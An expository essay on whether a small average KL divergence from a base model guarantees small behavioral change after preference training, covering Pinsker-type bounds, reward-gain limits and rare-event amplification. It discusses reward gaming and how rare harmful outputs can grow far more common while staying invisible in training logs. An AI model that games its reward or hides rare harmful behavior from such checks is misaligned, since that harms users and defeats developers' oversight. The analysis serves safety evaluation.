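# Whether a small average KL divergence guarantees small behavioral change

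## What KL divergence measures and how preference training uses it

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust a model that already writes fluent text so that people prefer its answers. In most versions, they also penalize the model for moving away from the original model. They measure that movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory that compares two probability distributions. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

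Suppose a developer finishes such a run and finds that the new model's KL divergence from the old one is 0.01 nats per token. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) The old model was tested for months. Because the divergence looks tiny, the developer concludes that the new model must behave almost the same way and postpones most of the tests.

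Some papers infer from a small average KL divergence that a model has changed little. *SliceFine* (2025), a paper on adapting pretrained networks to classification tasks, takes a small KL averaged over a dataset to mean that the new model's predictions stay close to the old one's. *Euston* (2026) applies the same reasoning in reverse to an 8-billion-parameter model trained with only a weak KL penalty to be less sycophantic about mathematics. Its developers say the weak penalty makes their separate test of general ability "load-bearing rather than a formality". Whether the inference is sound depends on what the reported KL is averaged over and what counts as a small change in behavior.

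### The definition

The base model is the model before preference training, which papers also call the reference policy. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes, it is most often a model that has already learned to follow instructions. The trained policy is the model after preference training, seen as a probability distribution over the responses it might give to each prompt. Write π for the trained policy and π₀ for the base model. For a single prompt,

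KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ],

where the sum runs over every possible response y. The fraction inside the logarithm is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the response is under the trained policy than under the base model. KL divergence is the average of the log of that ratio, over responses that the trained policy itself produces.

For a prompt where only two outcomes matter, refusing and answering, the base model might refuse 10% of the time and the trained policy 20%. Refusals contribute 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), about 0.139, to the KL divergence. Answers have become slightly less likely, so they contribute a negative amount, 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), about −0.094. The total is only about 0.044 nats, even though the refusal rate has doubled.

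KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. With the base model first, the same example gives 0.037 nats instead of 0.044, which is one reason the common phrase "KL distance" is imprecise. The gap between the two orders widens at the extremes. With the trained policy first, as in preference training, the divergence is infinite if the base model never refuses and the trained policy sometimes does, because the first term has a zero in its denominator. If the trained policy instead stops refusing altogether, the divergence is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.105 nats. The measure used in preference training is therefore much more sensitive to new behavior than to the loss of existing behavior. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses the opposite order because it focuses on lost abilities, and an average over the base model's outputs is directly sensitive to those.

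KL divergence is seldom infinite for real language models, because the last step of the computation gives every token some positive probability. New behavior therefore had a very small probability before training rather than zero, and the penalty for it is large but finite.

### Two averages and a sum

The definition so far covers one prompt. The figure that developers report is an average over many, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, point out. In full it is

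E over prompts x from D, E over responses y from π(·|x), of [ log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) ],

where D is the training prompt distribution. One average runs over prompts and the other over the trained policy's own responses. An overall figure of 0.05 nats is compatible with 0.05 nats on every prompt. It is equally compatible with 50 nats on one prompt in a thousand and no change at all on the rest.

There are infinitely many possible responses, so developers estimate the inner average by sampling some responses from the trained policy, computing the log ratio for each and taking the mean. Amini and colleagues note that this estimate is noisy and can even be negative, although the true value never is. A response that the trained policy gives once in a million tries will almost certainly be missing from the sample.

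A further complication is length. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The log of a product is a sum of logs, and it follows that

KL(response) = Σ over t of E[ KL of the next-token distributions at position t ],

with the earlier tokens drawn from the trained policy. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, put this in words as the expected sum of token-level KLs. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) has a short proof, which turns on the fact that the log ratio at position t depends only on the first t tokens, so everything written afterwards averages out.

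At the developer's 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a KL divergence of 10 nats. The per-token figure means that the typical token is about 1% more likely under the trained policy than under the base model. The per-response figure means that the typical response is e¹⁰ times more likely, or about 22,000 times. A slight preference for certain phrasings, repeated over a thousand tokens, can produce the larger figure, so it doesn't prove a dramatic change. But it doesn't rule one out either, because a single token with a KL of 10 nats, in a response where the other 999 are unchanged, gives the same per-token average.

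Published KL figures may be totals for a whole response or averages per token. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of the method to language models, aimed for totals of 6 nats on one task and 10 on another. Its continuations were 24 tokens long, so these targets were roughly 0.25 and 0.4 nats per token, far more than in the developer's log. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded any run that ended above 20, because larger values tended to go with repetitive text that gamed the reward. The training objective of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) instead divides the KL term by the length of the response. For a response of a thousand tokens, mistaking one unit for the other puts the figure off by a factor of a thousand.

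### The penalized objective and its solution

The other ingredient is the reward. People compare responses to the same prompt (in the work of Ziegler and colleagues they picked the best of four), and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. Its score is the proxy reward, U. It stands in for the true utility, the quality the designers want, and it is never a perfect stand-in. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

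E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where both terms are averages over training prompts and β sets the strength of the penalty. In common implementations, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accrues token by token.

The usual reason for the KL penalty, given by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, is that it limits the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the policy close to the kind of text that model was trained to judge. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, add a reason that would apply even if the reward were perfect. Without the penalty, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring response every time, with no variety.

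With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( U(x,y) / β ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by −β turns maximizing into minimizing, and absorbing the reward into the logarithm leaves KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) doesn't depend on π, only the KL divergence has to be minimized. It reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal, so the best π is π*.

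The formula multiplies each response's probability under the base model by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the refusal example, if the reward model scores refusals 0.81β higher than answers, the odds of refusing are multiplied by e^0.81, or about 2.25. They go from 1:9 to 1:4, and the refusal rate goes from 10% to 20%. Two responses with equal scores keep the same relative odds, and a response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero. As β shrinks, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the base model could already give, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

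Because the formula is exponential in the score, a score advantage of β multiplies a response's relative odds by about 2.7, and an advantage of 10β multiplies them by about 22,000. The multiplier is the same whether the advantage reflects real quality or a mistake by the reward model, so the trained model's behavior depends heavily on how large those mistakes can get (the issue of heavy-tailed reward errors).

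Real training only approximates this solution. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between their policies and the optimum after two million training samples, though further training largely closed it. The way the penalty is coded also matters. Tang and Munos show that a popular implementation steers the policy toward a different optimum, the one for KL with the models in the opposite order. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of adding the KL term to training and found that only one yields an unbiased gradient, meaning one that matches the objective's true gradient on average. The β in a configuration file is therefore weak evidence of how far a model has moved, and the measured KL divergence is better.

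### Penalties, caps and current practice

A KL budget rules out any policy beyond a fixed KL divergence from the base model, however high its reward. A KL penalty instead subtracts β times the divergence from the reward, so a policy can move further if its reward rises enough to make up for it. A policy that does at least as well as the base model on this penalized objective can therefore have a KL divergence no larger than its gain in reward divided by β. That limit is often loose. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a standard deviation of one under the base model and used β = 0.1 for one summarization task and 0.03 for another. A gain of three standard deviations would allow up to 30 nats in the first task and 100 in the second.

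They also found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments they chose a target KL and let β vary, raising it when the measured KL was above the target and lowering it when it was below. This works roughly like a cap, except that it also pushes the KL up to the target when it is below it.

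Lambert's textbook describes the KL penalty as the most popular regularizer in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training) as of 2026, but it is becoming less common elsewhere. DeepSeek's developers report that in domains such as mathematics, a weak penalty or none can give better results. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists recent recipes for reasoning and tool-using models that omit the penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Developers may still log the KL divergence in such runs, but the training objective doesn't penalize it.

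### Three meanings of "small behavioral change"

The developer concluded that the new model "behaves almost the same", which could mean at least three things. A small average KL divergence supports some of them much more strongly than others.

The claim could be that behaviors keep roughly the same frequency on prompts like those in training, so if the base model does something 10% of the time, the trained policy also does it about 10% of the time. This is the developer's best-supported reading, because a small enough KL divergence limits how far the frequency of any event can shift in percentage points, though not as a multiple of its starting frequency.

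A claim of small behavioral change could be about the expected value of some quantity, such as test accuracy or harm. How much that value can change when KL is small depends largely on whether the quantity has a ceiling. *TMS* (2026), which treats KL from the base model as a limit on how much a model forgets, assumes scores between 0 and 1 on a fixed set of prompts, and under that assumption expected values behave much like frequencies. Harm has no such ceiling, so its expected value can rise a lot even when harmful mistakes remain rare. For example, the base model might make a million-dollar mistake in one conversation out of ten million, and the trained policy in one out of ten thousand. The frequency rises by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but the expected loss per conversation rises from ten cents to a hundred dollars.

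The claim could also be about one particular situation, such as what a model with access to a company's files does when it comes across someone's password. The average over prompts gives this kind of claim the least support. If the situation makes up one in 100,000 training prompts, its KL divergence has a weight of 1/100,000 in the reported figure. If it never came up in training, its weight is zero, and the logged figure would be the same 0.01 whatever the new model does with the password.

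## What a small average KL divergence does guarantee

The developer's best-supported conclusion was that behaviors keep roughly the same frequency on prompts like those in training. Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, supports that conclusion and bounds how far any frequency can move. A related result bounds the change in expected values, such as an average test score, as long as extreme values are rare enough. Both results hold however the policy was trained.

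### How far frequencies can move

An event, in this setting, is any set of responses, such as all refusals or all responses that contain a phone number. The total variation distance (TV) between the trained policy and the base model is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a single prompt, Pinsker's inequality is

TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

*A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) first proves Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes, such as refusing and answering. If the base model refuses with probability q and the trained policy with probability p, the KL divergence equals the integral of (p − x) / (x(1 − x)) from x = q to x = p. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the KL divergence is at least four times the integral of (p − x), which is 2(p − q)². Rearranging gives |p − q| ≤ √(KL/2).

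A language model has far more than two possible responses, but sorting them into two groups cannot raise the KL divergence. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, shows this by writing the full KL divergence as the two-group divergence plus two terms, one for changes among responses in the event and one for changes among responses outside it. Neither term can be negative. For example, a model that refuses exactly as often as before but words its refusals differently has a positive KL divergence and an unchanged refusal rate.

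Pinsker's inequality is close to exact for common behaviors. At 0.01 nats it allows a change of up to 7.1 percentage points, and moving a behavior from 50% to 57% requires only about 0.0098 nats. In the earlier refusal example, where the rate went from 10% to 20% at 0.044 nats, the bound was nearly 15 points. The bound gets looser as behaviors get rarer, because x(1 − x) is then far below 1/4. A sharper bound exists for rare behaviors.

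The developer's KL figure is an average over many prompts, so the inequality has to survive averaging. It does, because of Jensen's inequality: the average of some square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. Hence

average TV ≤ average of √(KL / 2) ≤ √(average KL / 2).

*TMS* uses this step to limit the change in a model's average performance. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) uses it to compare two versions of a policy in preference training, one of which accounts for rewards that arrive late.

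The averaged guarantee covers only average frequencies. In the earlier case of 50 nats on one prompt in a thousand, the average KL is 0.05 nats, so Pinsker's inequality allows any event's average frequency to change by up to about 16 percentage points. The actual change is at most 0.1 percentage points, well within that bound, because the other 999 prompts are unaffected. But the model may behave completely differently on the one prompt that is affected.

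### Large KL divergences

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 100 points, and Pinsker's limit reaches 100 points at 2 nats. Beyond that it rules out nothing. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, from the late 1970s, still gives a limit there:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, like Pinsker's, also holds for averages over prompts. Canonne shows that its bound is at most √2 times Pinsker's, and it becomes the tighter of the two above about 1.6 nats. The table gives the largest change in any event's average frequency that each inequality allows, in percentage points.

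| Average KL per response (nats) | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| 1 | 70.7 | 79.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 93.0 |
| 10 | no limit | 99.998 |

The developer's 0.01 nats per token amounts to 10 nats for a 1,000-token response, so the last row applies, not the second. Its limit of 99.998 points is of no practical use, and better mathematics won't improve it much, because changes this large are possible at 10 nats. If the base model does something in one response out of 22,000, a policy that does it every time, and otherwise keeps the base model's relative odds, has a KL divergence of almost exactly 10 nats. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) has a version of the bound with a better constant for large KL, but at 10 nats it lowers the limit only to 99.997.

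An average KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token does support two narrower claims. Given the same text so far, the probability that the next token falls in any particular set differs between the two models by at most 7 percentage points, on average over the texts that the trained policy writes. And if the first few tokens determine whether an event happens, as they often do for refusals, the KL divergence of those tokens alone limits how much the event's frequency can change. If the first ten tokens carry 0.01 nats each, they total 0.1 nats, and the frequency of any event they determine can change by at most 22 percentage points. To use this second bound, a developer has to log the KL divergence by position, because the average over a whole response can be small even when the values at the start are large.

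Best-of-n sampling illustrates how close an ordinary method comes to these limits. The base model writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. No weights change, but the procedure as a whole acts as a new policy. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves under mild assumptions that this policy's KL divergence from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16. The base model writes a response that scores in the top 17% of its own outputs 17% of the time, while best-of-16 returns one about 95% of the time. This is a change of 78 percentage points, compared with the 96 that Pinsker's inequality would allow and the 92 that Bretagnolle–Huber would. So a divergence of less than 2 nats can be enough to make an occasional kind of response the usual one.

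### From frequencies to expected values

Pinsker's inequality also limits how much the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change. The average score equals the probability of scoring above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Each of those probabilities can change by at most the total variation distance, which is at most √(KL / 2), so average accuracy can also change by at most √(KL / 2). *TMS* gives a limit of √(2·KL), which is twice as large as necessary for such scores.

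The limit grows in proportion to the range of the quantity being measured. If a conversation can cost at most $1 million, an average KL of 0.01 nats guarantees that the expected cost per conversation rises by no more than about $70,000, which is too loose a limit to be useful.

Many quantities have no ceiling at all, or one so high that it tells a developer nothing. A different argument replaces the ceiling with a condition on how quickly extreme values become rare. It starts from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which writes the KL divergence as the largest value that a certain expression can take:

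KL(π ‖ π₀) = sup over h of { E_π[h] − log E_π₀[e^h] },

where h can be any function of the response for which the expression makes sense. Any particular h therefore gives a value no larger than the KL divergence. Let S be the score of interest and m its average under the base model, and choose h = λ(S − m) for some positive number λ. Rearranging gives

E_π[S] − m ≤ KL/λ + (1/λ) · log E_π₀[ e^(λ(S − m)) ].

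The left side is the gain in the average score. The expectation on the right is an exponential moment of the score, and everything depends on how large it gets. A score is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if the log of this moment is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. Roughly, its extremes are then no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The right side becomes KL/λ + λσ²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, and the result is

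gain ≤ σ · √(2·KL).

Any score between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, and substituting that value gives √(KL / 2) again. Canonne derives Pinsker's inequality in a similar way.

Mroueh applies the square-root bound to preference-trained models. The bound offers an explanation for earlier experiments in which proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Apart from the KL divergence, it depends only on σ, which describes the base model's rewards, so a better training algorithm cannot exceed it. Mroueh averages the inequality over prompts before choosing λ, so only the average KL over prompts matters. At 10 nats, where Pinsker's inequality gives no limit, the average score can rise by at most 4.5σ.

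The same limit applies to decreases in the average of S, because the argument also holds for −S. So if the true utility is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the base model, preference training cannot lower its average by more than σ·√(2·KL), however inaccurate the reward model is. At 0.01 nats per response, the limit is 0.14σ, which most developers would accept. At 10 nats, it is about 4.5σ, which would allow a disastrous drop.

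A stronger guarantee is available when the proxy reward is never off by more than a known amount ε. Mroueh shows that for best-of-n, the gain in true utility then differs from the gain in proxy reward by at most 2ε times the total variation distance. For best-of-16, the true gain falls short of the proxy gain by at most about 1.6ε. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) extends the square-root analysis to a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses among the n responses at random but favors those with higher proxy reward.

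### Why the exponential moment has to be finite

The square-root bound fails when the exponential moment is infinite. Suppose the probability that the base model's score exceeds s falls off like e^(−√s). The exponential moment is the average of e^(λs) over the base model's scores, and for any positive λ, e^(λs) grows faster than e^(−√s) shrinks, so the average is infinite. The inequality then puts no finite limit on the gain.

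*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies scores by how fast their tails fall, using an exponent θ. The probability of exceeding s falls at least as fast as a constant times e^(−(s/K)^θ), for some scale K. Sub-Gaussian scores have θ = 2. At θ = 1, the exponential moment is finite for small λ but may be infinite for large λ, and a weaker bound still holds. For tails between these two cases, Mroueh gives the bound σ·√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c is a scale parameter of the tail. With σ and c both equal to 1, the c·KL term raises the bound only from 0.14 to 0.15 at 0.01 nats, but from 4.5 to 14.5 at 10 nats. For θ below 1, the exponential moment can be infinite for every positive λ.

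Moving probability onto a response increases the KL divergence roughly in proportion to the logarithm of how rare the response was. Under a normal tail (with a standard deviation of 1), a score of s adds about s²/2 nats for each unit of probability moved onto it, so the reward gained per nat falls as s grows. Under the e^(−√s) tail, it adds only about √s nats, so the reward gained per nat rises with s. The guarantee itself therefore fails under such tails, not just its proof, because a small KL divergence can go with an arbitrarily large gain in reward.

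### The exact gain of the optimal policy

The square-root bound is a ceiling for every policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact gain for one policy in particular, the optimum π* of the penalized objective:

E_π*[U] − E_π₀[U] = β · [ KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*) ].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically. The proof starts by taking logs in the formula for π*, which gives U = β·log(π*/π₀) + β·log Z. The right side averages to β·KL(π* ‖ π₀) + β·log Z over the optimal policy's responses, and to −β·KL(π₀ ‖ π*) + β·log Z over the base model's responses. Subtracting the second average from the first removes Z and leaves the identity.

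In the refusal example, the KL divergences in the two directions were 0.044 and 0.037 nats, which add up to 0.081. Refusals rose by 10 percentage points and scored 0.81β higher than answers, so the average reward rose by 0.081β, which matches β times the sum of the two divergences.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the identity needs no sub-Gaussian assumption. But it does need the optimal policy to exist, which requires Z to be finite. Z is the average of e^(U/β) under the base model, which is an exponential moment, so the identity also fails to apply when the reward is heavy-tailed and has no upper bound.

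They also write that their result "disproves the previously believed scaling" of reward gain with the square root of KL. That is too strong. The identity contains β, and β changes with the KL divergence, so the formula alone doesn't show how the gain grows with KL. To find out, it helps to use their other form of the identity, in which the gain is the covariance, under the base model, between U and e^(U/β)/Z. When β is large the policy moves little, and e^(U/β)/Z is approximately 1 + (U − m)/β, where m is now the average of U under the base model. The gain is then about Var(U)/β. Each direction of the KL divergence is about Var(U)/(2β²). Eliminating β leaves

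gain ≈ SD(U) · √(2·KL),

which is the square-root law, with the standard deviation of the reward under the base model in place of σ. In the refusal example, this approximation gives 0.072β against the exact 0.081β.

If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution, the agreement is exact at every KL divergence. Both directions of the KL divergence equal σ²/(2β²), and the gain is σ²/β, which equals σ·√(2·KL). The square-root bound is therefore achievable, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as an upper bound that no policy attains. The identity also shows that not every reward follows a square-root curve at every KL divergence. If a reward has a ceiling, its gain levels off while √KL keeps rising.

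### How close real training comes to the limit

The covariance form needs only samples from the base model, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues could use it to estimate the largest possible gain before any training. One task was to make a 7-billion-parameter model respond safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers (the BeaverTails dataset). The other was to summarize Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, they drew 10,000 responses from the base model and computed the limit for KL divergences up to about 9 nats on the safety task and 8 on summarization. They then compared the limit with the gains from best-of-n and from two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, trying many settings for each algorithm. These are the largest reward gains they found within that range of KL.

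| | Safety | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |

On both tasks, best-of-n comes within 2% of the limit and GRPO reaches about three quarters of it. PPO does about as well as GRPO on safety but reaches only 55% of the limit on summarization. Even that figure comes from a run that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left out of their main comparison because it was too noisy. The run they included gained 0.187.

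Part of the agreement between best-of-n and the limit comes from how the limit is estimated. With 10,000 samples, the estimated KL divergence cannot exceed log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. Near that value, the estimated limit is the score of the best response among the 10,000, so best-of-10,000 must come close to it. The curves also agree at lower KL divergences, where this explanation is much weaker. The limited number of samples doesn't explain why PPO and GRPO fall short of the limit, because too few samples make the estimated limit too low, and correcting it would widen the gap.

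The shortfall matters to the developer because the identity describes the optimal policy, which PPO and GRPO did not find. Their policies moved further from the base model than their reward gains required. The extra divergence came from changes that the reward does not account for, and a log of reward and KL does not show what those changes are. The Pinsker and square-root bounds still apply to such policies, since neither assumes that training reached the optimal policy.

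### Conditions for relying on the guarantees

A developer who wants to infer small behavioral change from a small KL divergence needs all of the following.

- The quantity of interest has a modest range, or its extreme values are rare enough under the base model. Frequencies and test scores qualify automatically. Financial losses and raw reward-model scores may not.
- The prompts resemble those over which the developer averaged the KL divergence. *ThinkSafe* cautions that its own analysis doesn't establish that behavior carries over to a different prompt distribution. Modest shifts are manageable: if no prompt is more than twice as common in use as in training, the average KL at most doubles, and a limit of 7 points becomes 10.
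- The KL divergence is small for the whole response. To keep every average frequency within 5 points, Pinsker's inequality requires an average of no more than 0.005 nats per response. For responses of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.000005 nats per token, or one two-thousandth of what the developer logged.

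## How rare outputs become much more common at little cost

Suppose the developer's next run stays much closer to the base model, with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats for a whole response instead of for each token. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in any behavior's average frequency to about 7 percentage points. The developer can accept that change for refusals, which were already common. But a 7-point rise would take a behavior from one in a million of the base model's responses to one in 14 of the new model's. The actual limit for such rare behavior is much tighter, but it still allows the behavior to become more than a thousand times as common.

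### The price of a rare event

Let q be the probability of some event under the base model and p its probability under the trained policy. Sorting responses into two groups never raises the KL divergence, so the cheapest way to get from q to p is to move probability between the groups and leave the relative odds within each group alone. The cost is then the KL divergence for two outcomes:

KL = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln[ (1 − p)/(1 − q) ].

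When p and q are both small, the second term is close to −(p − q). If q is also much smaller than p, this is nearly −p, and

KL ≈ p · ln(p/q) − p.

The log ratio can be large for responses in the event, but those responses make up only a fraction p of the average.

If an event has a probability q of one in a million, raising it to p = 0.0016 makes the event 1,600 times as likely. Since ln(1,600) is about 7.4, this requires a KL divergence of about 0.0016 × (7.4 − 1), or 0.01 nats. Over ten million responses, the event would occur about 16,000 times instead of about 10.

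The frequency has risen by only 0.16 percentage points, which is consistent with Pinsker's inequality. The inequality limits the difference p − q but puts no useful limit on the ratio p/q. The table gives the highest frequency an event can reach when the KL divergence is 0.01 nats per response.

| Frequency under the base model | Highest frequency at 0.01 nats | Rise in percentage points | Times as common |
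|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 57.1% | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 14.5% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.82% | 0.72 | 8.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.38% | 0.37 | 38 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.16% | 0.16 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.08% | 0.08 | 790,000 |

Pinsker's limit is 7.1 points in every row, which is about 45 times the largest possible rise for the one-in-a-million event. The figures in the table also hold for averages over prompts, because the two-outcome KL divergence is convex, so concentrating the rise on a few prompts can't produce the same average rise with a smaller average KL divergence.

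### One string or a whole class of outputs

The KL divergence needed to raise an output to a given frequency grows slowly as its starting frequency falls. Raising an output to one response in 1,000 takes 0.006 nats if it starts at one in a million and 0.013 nats if it starts at one in a billion. Even a starting probability of e^−1000, roughly one in 10^434, requires only about 1 nat.

Probabilities as small as e^−1000 are ordinary for text. If the base model gives each token a probability of about 37%, a particular 1,000-token response has a probability of e^−1000. Kwa and colleagues searched for a short token sequence that a reward model would score highly, and the best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the base model. A policy that produced this exact sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model, so a limit on KL divergence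 would seem to protect well against strange outputs.

The protection is weaker when many different strings would do the same thing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that two sentences can give the same dangerous recipe with the ingredients in a different order, and that a test for one exact sentence misses the other. So the relevant q is the total probability of every response that would cause the harm. Suppose each version of a harmful answer has probability e^−1000, but there are so many versions that their total probability is one in a million. Making one particular version appear in one response out of 1,000 requires a KL divergence of about 1 nat. Making the whole class that common requires only 0.006 nats, about 170 times less. A developer who looks up the log-probability of a single bad example will therefore overestimate the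 KL divergence required, often by a large factor.

For some harmful classes, q is not very small. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Some of these may be false alarms, since an automated judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would produce a similar pattern. But the same judge flagged only 18% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the result. If a harmful answer to a prompt has a probability of one in 10,000, raising it to one in 100 requires a KL divergence of about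 0.036 nats on that prompt.

### When a single occurrence matters

Expected harm is frequency times severity, and KL divergence limits only the frequency. In the earlier example, raising the frequency of a million-dollar mistake from one conversation in ten million to one in ten thousand requires a KL divergence of only 0.0006 nats. With the full 0.01 nats, the mistake could happen in about one conversation in 840, raising the expected loss per conversation from ten cents to about $1,200. This limit from the rare-event formula is lower than the $70,000 from Pinsker's inequality, but it is still about 12,000 times the original loss.

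Whether a developer should worry about this depends on the stakes. *Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, calls a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much, so that only average behavior matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If a coding assistant starts giving variables silly names in 16,000 responses out of ten million, users complain, the developer retrains it, and little is lost. But if the rare output deletes a customer's backups, even the first occurrence does serious damage before the developer can retrain the assistant.

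Christiano also gives a formal version. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can matter, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has learned from its latest data. The low-stakes goal is to keep the total shortfall relative to an aligned system to at most a constant times ρk√T. The average shortfall per decision is then at most a constant times ρk/√T. This is a good guarantee when ρ is small, but if ρ grows a thousandfold, T has to grow a millionfold to bring the bound on the average back to where it was. Christiano therefore splits the alignment problem into low stakes and "handling catastrophes". In Christiano's account, low-stakes settings can still be dangerous, because a situation can also deteriorate through thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

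A small average KL divergence is useful evidence in low-stakes settings but much weaker evidence in high-stakes ones. If a base model produces some output with a probability of one in a billion, it has a 1% chance of producing it at least once in ten million responses. If training raises the probability to one in ten million, that chance rises to 63%. This change adds less than four ten-millionths of a nat per response to the average KL divergence, which is far too little for a developer to notice in a training log.

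The Alignment Research Center (ARC) met a related problem in a different use of KL divergence. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the chance of catastrophic behavior, meaning behavior that must never occur in the real world, by fitting a statistical model to a network's internal activity. One version chooses the fit that minimizes a KL divergence. A feature such as "lethality" might be highly informative about catastrophes but almost useless for typical inputs. Because KL divergence is an average, leaving that feature out of the fit would barely increase it. ARC would like to replace KL divergence with a measure more sensitive to such differences, and describes finding one as a major open question.

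### KL divergence as evidence

The same numbers show how hard such a change is to notice. Suppose a tester knows the probabilities that both models give to every response and wants to work out which model wrote a batch of them. Each response multiplies the odds in favor of the trained policy by its likelihood ratio. If the trained policy wrote the batch, each response raises the log of the odds by the KL divergence on average. This evidence adds up across independent responses. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same property in its own setting to work out how much data it takes to tell two models apart. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so at 0.01 nats per response the tester needs about 300 responses.

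That figure is an average, which is misleading for a rare event. If the whole 0.01 nats comes from the one-in-a-million event, 300 responses have only a 38% chance of containing it. A single occurrence gives odds of nearly 1,600 to 1 against the base model, while a sample without the event slightly favors the base model. The tester needs about 1,900 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing the event. For the one-in-a-billion output that has risen to one in ten million, the tester needs more than 8 million responses to reach an average of 20 to 1.

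The developer's first run had a KL divergence of 10 nats per response, which is large enough that a single response usually shows that the model has changed. But this doesn't help the developer find out what changed. A harmful response that has become 1,600 times as likely has a log ratio of 7.4, which doesn't stand out among responses whose average log ratio is 10.

Measuring the divergence on the base model's responses instead makes rare increases even harder to detect. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes training a model to produce a rare event more often, which makes the event's original probability easier to estimate. In one test, a penalty computed from base-model samples failed to control how the model changed within the event. A batch of B such samples misses an event of probability μ with probability (1 − μ)^B, so a batch of 1,000 misses a one-in-a-million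 event 99.9% of the time.

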